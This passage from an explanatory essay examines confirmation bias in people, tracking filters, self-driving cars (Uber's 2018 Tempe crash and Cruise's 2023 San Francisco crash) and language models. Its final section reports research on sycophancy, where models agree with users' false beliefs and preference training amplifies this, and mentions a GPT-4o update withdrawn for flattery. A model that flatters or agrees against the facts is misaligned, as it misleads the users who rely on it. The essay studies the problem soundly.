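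The strategy fails when the hypothesis is too narrow. If all 20 suspected flights carried smuggled goods, but so did 200 others, the inspector could search every suspected flight without discovering her mistake. The 2-4-6 task has the same structure, because every set that goes up by two is also increasing. People do not usually know in advance whether their hypothesis is too narrow, so a sensible searcher would also make some negative tests.

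Some evidence suggests that people care about more than hearing "yes". In one experiment, participants chose questions from a list to find out whether someone was an introvert or an extrovert. When the list included questions that would distinguish the two, they mostly chose those, and their preference for positive tests was weak. An earlier version of the experiment had offered only questions that presumed an answer, such as what the person disliked about noisy parties, and made people look much more biased.

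The coordinator aboard the Vincennes searched for evidence reasonably. His second challenge to the aircraft was a positive test of the idea that it was an F-14. If Crist was right that the coordinator stayed convinced of this idea after the reply, his mistake was in how he used the reply.

### Could apparent confirmation bias be rational?

The Stanford death-penalty study has long been a standard example of irrationality because, on average, supporters reported becoming more convinced that executions deter murder, and opponents less convinced. Jern and colleagues argue that good reasoners could have responded the same way.

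They accept that the same evidence cannot move two people's beliefs in opposite directions in the simplest case, where both people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and nothing else affects that likelihood. But something else often does affect it. In their simplest example, two passers-by see an unfinished chess game in which white is ahead. One thinks that Smith is playing white, and the other thinks that Jones is. The first becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and the second that Jones is, and neither has reasoned badly.

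Their model of the Stanford study works like this:

1. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, and she is also 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't.
2. If the experts are right, a study will find the truth 90% of the time. If they are wrong, their prejudices interfere, and a study is equally likely to go either way.
3. Two studies will therefore disagree with each other 18% of the time if the experts are right, but 50% of the time if they are wrong.
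4. Alice reads two studies that disagree. This suggests to her that the experts are wrong, and so that the death penalty works. Her confidence rises to about 88%.

Bob starts with the opposite opinions, and the same two studies lower his confidence in deterrence from 20% to about 12%. Neither Alice nor Bob could have predicted this. Before reading anything, Alice would have put the chance that the studies agreed at 60%, and if they had agreed, her confidence would have dropped to about 75% on average. So she obeys the martingale property, which means that her expected confidence after reading the studies equals her confidence before.

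We therefore can't infer irrationality just from seeing two groups' beliefs move apart. Jern and colleagues do not claim that this shows the Stanford participants were rational, and it doesn't, because nobody asked the participants what they assumed about experts. The model also predicts that supporters who had already read the favourable study would become less confident after reading the unfavourable one, but they became slightly more confident. We can't tell whether this is noise, because the original article did not report how much the answers varied.

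Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that controlled participants' prior beliefs. They showed 417 participants a chart of how common four invented diseases were. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants had to say which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. Depending on which diseases the results named, a good reasoner should have become more certain of the class, become less certain, or stayed equally certain.

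Among participants who first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of those whose results should have made no difference. Without that prompt, participants who should have become more certain most often became less certain. When participants should have become less certain, between 52% and 63% did. So prior beliefs affected people's conclusions in roughly the way they should, but many individuals still got it wrong. The experiment is also some evidence that beliefs can become stronger in response to conflicting results even when people don't feel strongly about the matter, since participants are unlikely to have cared much about imaginary diseases.

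The Stanford researchers had anticipated part of this defence. They accepted that it is reasonable to doubt a study because its conclusion is surprising, as most of us would doubt a report that herbs cure cancer. But they objected when people judged studies by a belief and then used those studies to strengthen the same belief.

Interpreting new evidence in the light of prior beliefs sounds like the double use of suspicion on the noisy circuit, but it isn't always a mistake. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, a doctor thinks that a patient has one of four diseases. Two belong to one class and have chances of 40% and 25%, which makes 65% for the class. The two in the other class have chances of 30% and 5%. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. One test names the 40% disease and a second test names the 5% disease. The doctor should conclude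 that the second result is probably wrong, and her confidence in the first class should rise to about 82%. If she ignores the second result altogether, she will reach about 90%, which is overconfident because the result she doubts could still be right.

### Explaining away the evidence

Gershman defends people's resistance to contrary evidence with an argument from the philosophy of science. A theory makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, an auxiliary hypothesis may be false rather than the theory. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. Instead of rejecting the theory, two astronomers dropped the assumption that no further planet was pulling on Uranus and worked out where that planet must be. Observers found Neptune the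 following year.

Let $h$ be the theory and $a$ the auxiliary hypothesis, and suppose that the evidence $d$ shows only that they are not both true. Then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

Suppose a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a prediction that turns out to be false. If someone was 90% sure of the theory but only 50% sure of the assumption, their confidence in the theory should drop to about 82%. If they were 90% sure of both, it should drop to about 47%. So it can be rational to keep a well-supported theory and blame a doubtful assumption.

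The theory always becomes less probable unless someone was certain of it or gave the auxiliary no chance at all. The formula can justify giving up a belief slowly, but not holding it more firmly after each failure. It also assumes that, if the theory is right, some other auxiliary hypothesis makes the surprising evidence almost certain. An undiscovered planet can do this for an orbit that departs from its predicted path. But the same reasoning later misled Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers. He attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan, and died believing in it. The real explanation was Einstein's theory of gravity.

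In the radar example, the equivalent of Vulcan would be the idea that an attacker is climbing to disguise itself as an airliner. A few attackers might do this, but the one in seven attackers that climb already include them. If an observer thinks of the disguise only after seeing the climb, and then treats the climb as what he expected all along, he has given the idea a probability it did not have before.

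Gershman calls it an unresolved empirical question whether people are rational in this way, but he describes one experiment that gives the idea some support. Participants looked for gold in two imaginary mines, knowing that someone might secretly have changed what they found. In one condition a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold, and in another a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. People sensibly learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition. But they also tended to learn more from good results overall, which the rational explanation may not account for.

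### Is it fair to check some evidence more carefully?

People spend more time looking for flaws in evidence they disagree with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that this can be reasonable, because time is limited and a surprising result is more worth checking than an expected one. Two people who check different studies find different flaws, so they no longer have the same evidence and may reasonably disagree more than before. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) notes that Kelly contrasts this practice with Kripkean dogmatism, the habit of dismissing contrary evidence out of hand. Someone who scrutinises a study has to find a flaw in it before rejecting it.

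As Kevin Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization*, Kelly accepts that the defence works only for people who do not realise they are being selective. If you know you've checked only the studies you disliked, you shouldn't be surprised that those are the only ones where you found flaws. And when you look for a flaw and fail to find one, you should trust the study more.

For example, suppose a study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader who looks for an existing flaw finds it half the time. She has a 25% chance of finding one. If she doesn't, the probability of a flaw should fall to one-third. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 50%, so she shouldn't expect selective checking alone to lower her trust in the study. But if she remembers the flaws she found and forgets the searches that failed, her opinion will drift toward distrust.

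Dorst thinks that rational people's opinions can drift in a predictable direction even when they know they are being selective. He also thinks that models like Jern and colleagues' leave out the most important fact about polarisation, that people can often predict their own changes of mind. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on a philosophical distinction that most students at Oxford accepted and most at Harvard rejected. He could predict which view he would come to hold at each place, though his choice of university was no evidence about the distinction. The standard rule implies that such a predictable change of opinion is irrational.

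Dorst answers that evidence is often ambiguous, so even a rational person can't be sure how to respond to it. The reader knows what to think if she finds a flaw, but if she finds none, she may wonder whether she has missed something. In his model, her probability of a flaw should then be two-thirds if she missed one and one-third if there isn't one, but she can't tell which response is right. On average, searching raises her probability of a flaw from 50% to 58%. Each search should still make her beliefs more accurate on average. But over hundreds of searches in Dorst's simulations, people who are better at finding flaws in opposing evidence drift steadily towards their own side. His proof that such a drift can be almost certain in advance assumes that people forget the details of each search but keep the confidence it left them with.

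It is debatable whether someone who has only failed to find a flaw should ever be at two-thirds. One could argue that she should not, because the failed search is all the evidence she has, and it is the same whether or not a flaw exists. This argument is stronger for a program whose designers have measured how often it finds flaws. If it finds half of them, a failed search has one correct interpretation, and the program should be at one-third.

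Dorst may be right about each search, but he accepts that someone choosing a policy for a whole lifetime would expect to be more accurate without selective scrutiny. An engineer designing a machine is in a similar position, because the design determines how the machine will treat all the evidence it meets. Dorst also cites findings that telling people to be unbiased does little good but getting them to examine both sides equally helps, and an engineer could require a program to do that.

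He also remarks that researchers lack good standards for judging when confirmation bias is irrational. This is a fair complaint about studies of political opinions, where nobody knows what the participants assumed. It matters less for a machine that identifies aircraft, because its designers can write down the assumptions and check how it uses them.

### The failures a machine would have to avoid

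A machine that was resistant to confirmation bias, including scenario fulfillment, would have to avoid the following:

1. **Neglect.** It gives relevant evidence a likelihood ratio of 1, or a ratio much closer to 1 than the evidence deserves.
2. **Distortion.** It lets its current belief about this case change the likelihood ratio of new evidence, after that belief has already entered through the prior.
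3. **Repeated counting.** It treats several reports from one source as independent.
4. **Discarding.** It throws out evidence that is probably wrong, instead of giving it the weight that its reliability warrants.
5. **Free excuses.** It invents an explanation for contrary evidence after seeing it, without counting how improbable that explanation was beforehand.
6. **One-sided testing.** It keeps making tests that would come out the same way if a serious rival hypothesis were true.
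7. **Forgetting the search.** It updates on what it found without allowing for where it looked, how hard it looked and what it failed to find.

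## Can a machine without emotions or human training data lock on to a false belief?

Some of these failures appear in a tracking filter, a program only a few lines long that estimates a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's altitude, by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. It has no emotions, and nobody trains it on human judgments. Instead of a belief, it has an estimate and a variance, which is the average squared error it calculates for that estimate.

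The standard tracking filter is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to guide and track aircraft, ships and spacecraft.

### How the filter weighs a new reading

In its simplest form, the filter follows one quantity and goes through four steps for each reading:

1. It predicts the quantity's present value. If the designers assume that the quantity stays the same, the prediction is just the previous estimate.
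2. It adds some process noise to the variance. This is the designers' allowance for how much the quantity may have changed unpredictably since the last reading.
3. It calculates the gain, $K = P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance after step 2 and $R$ is the variance of the measurement errors.
4. It moves the estimate towards the new reading by a fraction $K$ of the difference between them, and lowers the variance to $(1-K)P$.

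A filter with a gain of 1 would replace its estimate with each new reading, and one with a gain near 0 would barely change its estimate. The steps are a version of Bayes' rule for errors that follow a bell curve. $P$ measures how uncertain the prior is, and $R$ how unreliable the evidence is.

The formula for the variance does not contain the reading, so a reading reduces the filter's calculated uncertainty by the same amount whether it matches the prediction or contradicts it. This is correct if the designers' assumptions are true, but it also means that no reading can increase that uncertainty, however far it is from the prediction.

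### Missing a climb

Suppose an aircraft flies level while a filter receives 50 altitude readings. The filter's designers expect the aircraft to stay level, so they set the process noise to zero. The filter assumes that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 100 feet, which is one unit in this example. To keep the arithmetic simple, the actual readings contain no error.

With no process noise and no information at the start, the filter's estimate is the average of all the readings so far. After 50 readings its variance is 1/50, and the gain for the next reading is 1/51.

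The aircraft then climbs by one unit per reading. After ten readings it has climbed 10 units (1,000 feet), but the average has risen only to 55/60, or 0.92 units (92 feet). The filter calculates a typical error of about 0.13 units, but the actual error is 70 times larger. If the aircraft levelled off at its new height, the filter would need another 485 readings to come within one unit of it.

Radar sometimes picks up a bird or a wave, so designers often add a gate, which rejects any reading too far from the prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gate at three standard deviations rejects only about one good reading in 370. In this example, the gate accepts the first three readings of the climb. The fourth is 3.89 units from the prediction, and the limit is about 3.03, so the filter rejects it. Nothing then changes the estimate or widens the gate, and each new reading is further from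 the prediction than the last, so the filter will reject everything until the aircraft comes back down.

A third design keeps the gain fixed at 0.5. This amounts to assuming a process noise half as large as the measurement variance.

| Readings since the climb began | True altitude | Running average | Running average with gate | Fixed gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
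| 3 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 9.00 |

The fixed-gain filter follows the climb about one unit behind, but its estimate is less steady in level flight. If the readings had the noise the filter is designed for, its error variance there would be one third of the measurement variance, compared with one fiftieth for the running average after 50 readings, so its typical error would be 58 feet instead of 14. It would also jump 25 units after a single stray reading of 50, which would move the ungated average by only about one.

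Real aircraft trackers usually estimate the rate of climb as well as the altitude, so a steady climb would not cause this problem. But their designers still have to decide how much that rate may change, and the same problem can arise if they allow for too little change.

The two running averages go wrong for different reasons. The one without a gate applies Bayes' rule exactly but wrongly assumes that the altitude never changes, like a captain who starts from odds that his intelligence does not justify. The gated one also discards evidence, treating each odd reading as a sensor error, which is reasonable once but much less so the seventh time in a row.

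After a few distant readings in a row, a program should stop dismissing them as strays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reading in a hundred is a stray, strays occur independently, and the odds of a real change in altitude are 1 to 10,000. After a change, distant readings are almost certain, so each one multiplies the odds of a change by about 100. The first raises them to 1 to 100, the second to even, and the third to 100 to 1. A stuck sensor could also produce a run of odd readings, so a careful program would check for that too. The gated filter checks for neither a change nor a stuck sensor, because it compares each reading only with its prediction and never with the other readings it has rejected.

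### Filters that diverge in practice

Engineers call this failure filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of how scientists combine models with observations, describes it as a dramatic departure from the truth that the filter can no longer correct. This often happens after the filter has repeatedly underestimated its error. Once its estimated error variance is far smaller than the measurement noise, the filter may start to give the observations almost no weight.

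The review lists among the causes neglected errors in the model, as in the climb example, and measurement errors that the filter wrongly treats as unrelated. The second cause is the same repeated counting that made an observer too sure of a military code. If the 50 level readings had contained only five independent measurements, the variance should have been 1/5, and the filter would have been far too confident before the climb began.

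Overconfidence can also come from approximations. For example, a radar measures distance and direction, and converting these into a position on a map takes nonlinear formulas. Filters for such problems use an approximation near the predicted position to calculate the gain, which is the weight given to a new reading. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) shows that these filters tend to lower the variance as though this gain were optimal, which it usually isn't. So they overestimate how much each reading has helped, and the resulting confidence can prevent later readings from correcting the estimate.

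Filters built to withstand stray readings are also at risk. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) tests such filters for divergence in simulations. A filter fails if, after it should have settled, its squared error exceeds the largest squared error that an ordinary Kalman filter produced in any trial under the same conditions.

The simplest remedy for an overconfident filter is to assume more process noise, and a well-designed filter need not diverge in the situations its designers foresaw. But Arkin's argument needs the premise that only stress, emotion and the need for closure can make a system persist in a false belief, and the example refutes that premise.

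### Tempe, 2018: a car that kept changing its classification

Machines that contain filters can also fail in other ways. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one human operator on board to supervise it.

The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.) The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system followed her until the end without ever classifying her as a pedestrian:

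| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane; not in the car's way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
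| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane; not in the car's way |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its way |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how this happened. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software went back to treating the woman as stationary, or as a bicycle that would travel along its lane.

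The system changed its classification of the woman too readily. At every switch it gave past observations no weight, much as a filter with a gain of 1 would, which is the opposite of how a diverged filter behaves. Yet until 1.5 seconds before impact, every switch left in place the false conclusion that she was not in the car's way. That conclusion persisted because the software kept discarding the evidence that would have overturned it, although someone who saw only the conclusion might have thought the system was failing to respond to new evidence.

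The system's designers had also not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still have predicted a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Avoiding the collision required harder braking than Uber allowed, both when the delay began and when it ended, so the design called only for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The delay governed action rather than belief, but it involved the same trade-off as the gate, because protecting against false alarms slowed the system's response to a real emergency.

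The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone distracted her, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That suggests the sensors had supplied enough information. But Uber ran the simulation itself and tested several changes together, so it doesn't show how much difference discarding the earlier positions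 made.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision in the wrong place

A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, came closer to scenario fulfillment. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a redacted analysis of the crash that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

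Before the first collision, the taxi's software was tracking both the pedestrian and the other car. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, so it lacked the hypothesis that the car would hit her. After the car hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, compares this to "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. The taxi braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected an object in the space ahead. Exponent calculated that it would have had to brake half a second earlier to avoid her.

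The later error developed as follows:

1. The software detected an impact and used its latest tracking data to work out which part of the taxi had been involved.
2. The laser sensors had a view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and the software concluded that this was a side collision.
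3. For a frontal collision it would have made an emergency stop. For a side collision it pulled over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the software's map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.
4. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the taxi drove off again and reached 7.7 mph.
5. One of its cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.
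6. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, and one wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software responded as it would to a malfunction, and the taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

In the second step, the software used an existing belief to interpret new evidence. This can be reasonable, since knowing where a person was just before an impact helps to locate the impact. But here the tracking data were poor, and the software acted as though they were conclusive. It then continued the manoeuvre despite two kinds of contrary evidence, the legs and the wheel. On the published facts, the taxi kept acting on a false hypothesis until a safeguard against a different problem stopped it.

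The software may also have distorted the evidence, but this is less clear. A mismatch between wheels is as consistent with a trapped person as with a malfunction, and the software treated it as a malfunction. This would be distortion if the software read the wheel data differently after classifying the collision as frontal, but it may treat every such mismatch as a malfunction. The redactions also leave it unclear whether the software could revise its classification of the collision or represent a person under the taxi. If it could do neither, it lacked the right hypothesis here too.

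Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, warns readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the most favourable picture possible. Even so, Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. It found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman sees this as a reason to look beyond broken parts to functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation.

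The taxi was under no time pressure to move, either. Remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He also criticises the industry's habit of citing superior sensors and fast reactions as evidence of safety, which resembles Arkin's point that robots may have better sensors than people. The camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, so better sensors alone would not have helped.

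### Engineering faults or cognitive biases?

An engineer might object that these failures are not cognitive biases. Someone chose a bad setting for the filter, Uber wrote a bad rule for reclassified objects, and Cruise's software had a bad map and a bad collision detector. In a person, scenario fulfillment has psychological causes such as fear or a wish for certainty. The machines' failures had no such causes, and they ended, or should have ended, when somebody changed the code.

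The objection is right about the causes, but a cognitive bias is not defined by its cause. The gated filter departs from Bayes' rule every time a long quiet period ends in a steady climb. Good evidence for one estimate raises the filter's computed confidence, and it then gives contrary readings no weight. If a radar operator ignored readings this way, we would call it neglect, and the altitude he reported would be just as wrong as the filter's.

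The match has limits. The gated filter neglects evidence but does not distort it, since it never records a climb as a descent. Uber's software did something closer to the reverse of confirmation bias. A wrong label on a map is false information, and the filter without a gate draws correct inferences from a set of hypotheses that omits the truth, which statisticians call a misspecified model. "Engineering fault" describes these well. It describes the gated filter and the taxi's response to the impact less completely, because those failures were partly caused by how the program treated evidence against an earlier conclusion.

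The filter is also the only one of these examples that involves no learning from data. Exponent describes the part of Cruise's software that predicted movement as a deep learning model, so the taxi's behavior is not evidence of what a machine without training data would do. Uber's rule about discarding earlier positions, however, was a design choice.

The objection is strongest on what people can do about the problem. Nobody can edit a radar operator's response to fear, whereas Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that a software update would have kept the taxi stationary. This supports Arkin's later wording, that engineers can develop robots so that they are not vulnerable. But copying software can spread defects as well as fixes, and Cruise estimated that all 950 units running the software had the defect. The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides reached different judgments from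 much of the same information, while 950 copies of one program would tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

Someone also has to discover the defect before they can repair it. Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions occur at random at that rate, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without one.

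## Do learned biases come from the training data, the objective or the design?

The tracking filter learned nothing from examples, so its failure came entirely from its designers' choices. Most AI systems now learn from data, which can give them biases that nobody chose. Suppose engineers had trained a program to recognise aircraft using the American challenges from the month before the shootdown, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The program would learn that an aircraft of either kind is 98% likely to be military, because the records omit the airliners that flew past unchallenged. It could then apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still go wrong because its prior was so bad.

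### Where a bias can enter

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, and list five sources of it:

1. **Training data.** A self-driving car that learned only in Pittsburgh would pick up Pittsburgh's driving customs.
2. **Focus.** A program uses information that it should ignore, or ignores information that it should use.
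3. **Processing.** The algorithm itself departs from the standard. Engineers often choose this on purpose, for example when they accept an estimate that is slightly off on average because it is steadier on small samples.
4. **Transfer.** People use a system in a setting it wasn't made for, such as an American self-driving car on British roads.
5. **Interpretation.** A person or another program misreads the output.

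The last category would include the Vincennes officers, if they mistook a range for an altitude, and Cruise's collision software, which treated a poor estimate of the pedestrian's position as conclusive.

Danks and London also count ethical governors like Arkin's as a source of processing bias, because a governor changes decisions that a neutral algorithm would have made. Their example is a weapon that will not fire near a protected historical site. They approve of this bias. It is not a cognitive bias, since it doesn't change what the robot concludes about the target.

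Their list has no separate entry for the objective, meaning whatever the training process rewards, and they don't claim that it is complete. The objective matters a great deal for language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. Developers usually make one in three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The developers show a network an enormous amount of text and adjust it until it predicts each next piece well.
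2. **Instruction tuning.** They train it further on examples of requests with suitable answers.
3. **Preference training.** People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to give answers of the kind people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A model may not go through every stage of training. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes models pretrained on 35 European languages and computer code. Some were then instruction-tuned, but none had yet had preference training.

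Human errors could enter at every stage of training, through the people who wrote the pretraining text, wrote the example answers or compared answers. Developers choose the network's design before any of this.

### Swapping the instruction data

To find out which stage matters most, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data. OLMo's developers had used a collection called Tulu-2, and T5's had used one called Flan. The swap gave four combinations, and the researchers trained each of them three times with different random seeds. (A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.)

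They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. For 30 of these, they used a benchmark with 1,000 cases per bias, mostly management decisions. Each case has two versions. In the neutral version of an anchoring test, the researchers ask the model what share of a resource it would allocate. In the other version, they first ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. They convert the difference between the answers to a score from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicate the bias people typically show and negative scores indicate its reverse. They treat scores between about −0.09 and 0.09 as noise.

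These are the average scores for four of the biases:

| | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, clearly depends on the pretrained model. So does belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Negativity bias seems to depend on the instruction data, but it varied so much between seeds (from −0.68 to 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2) that the apparent link may be due to chance.

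Itzhak and colleagues measured how well the models fell into groups across all 32 biases, using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each model is much closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. So the pretrained model mattered more, but even these groups overlapped a lot. On average, models built on different pretrained models were only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one, and for instruction data the difference was 4%. When the researchers compared scores scenario by scenario, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance, so that data had some effect.

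The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 for clustering by pretrained model and 0.014 for clustering by instruction data.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of these biases. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the pretrained model matters more than the instruction data. OLMo and T5 differ in pretraining text, size and architecture, and any of these could explain the result. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same network on different collections, which the researchers ruled out as too expensive. For finetuning, they trained only a small set of added weights and used a much reduced version of Flan. The resulting models' average scores correlated only moderately (0.49 and 0.59) with those of the original, fully finetuned models.

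The pretrained models showed little bias before instruction tuning, which also fits poorly with this conclusion. On invalid arguments, OLMo's belief bias was 0.00 before its original instruction tuning and 0.53 after it. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which instruction tuning brings out. This may be right, because a model that can't yet answer questions sensibly has little chance to show a bias. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%, the two pretrained models scored 28.6% and 23.0%. But nobody has measured the latent bias directly.

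### Human text also contains good reasoning

Even if biases come from pretraining text, a model doesn't have to inherit the average writer's mistakes. The text also includes probability textbooks, mathematical proofs, accident investigations and a large literature warning about confirmation bias, so predicting it well means predicting careful writers as well as careless ones. If a document looks like the answer key to a statistics exam, for example, the most likely next number is the correct one. Pretraining therefore rewards some ability to reason correctly, and later training could make the model use that ability more often.

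The scores reported by Itzhak and colleagues give this argument some support. The average score for confirmation bias was within the noise in all four combinations, and some biases were the reverse of the human ones. For example, OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.55 on the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own. A reversal like this is hard to explain if models simply copy human errors.

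This support is fairly weak, though. The models were small and got only about half the exam questions right even after instruction tuning, and an average near zero can hide biases in opposite directions that cancel out. A model can also learn the right rule without applying it, because the same pretraining taught it to continue other kinds of text. In thrillers, a feared radar contact usually does turn out to be an attacker, so a model given a tense account of a ship under threat might continue it as a thriller.

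So human text doesn't doom a model to human biases, but it doesn't protect the model from them either. (How strongly current models show confirmation bias is a separate question, which needs direct tests.)

### Rewarding agreement

The best-studied bias from preference training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that an early study by Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading AI assistants across a variety of writing tasks. They also examined the human comparisons that developers use for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering.

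These findings suggested that preference training was to blame, but they did not explain when it would make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out mathematically. In preference training, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, ideal training gives

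$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but with a factor for people's approval where the likelihood ratio would be.

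Suppose the factor is 3 and the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training raises the odds to 3 to 4, so the model then agrees 43% of the time. If the reward had favoured correction equally strongly, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 12, or 8%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree about 3% of the time afterwards, so preference training adds far fewer errors where the model was already reliable.

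Human preferences determine the factor, but a few excellent corrections can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. In the usual method, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose people compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time when comparing it with any of the first nine, but only 1% of the time when comparing it with the tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons, yet its reward is about 0.1 lower than the corrections' average reward.

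Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models using factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then had a model without preference training write several answers to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common when the rewards favoured agreement and less common when they favoured correction. A version of the model with full preference training was more sycophantic than the version without it.

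The reward model can only have learned its preference for agreement from people. Some may favour agreement because it feels supportive, while others may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this. Sycophancy therefore comes from both the data and the objective, because optimisation strengthens a modest human preference.

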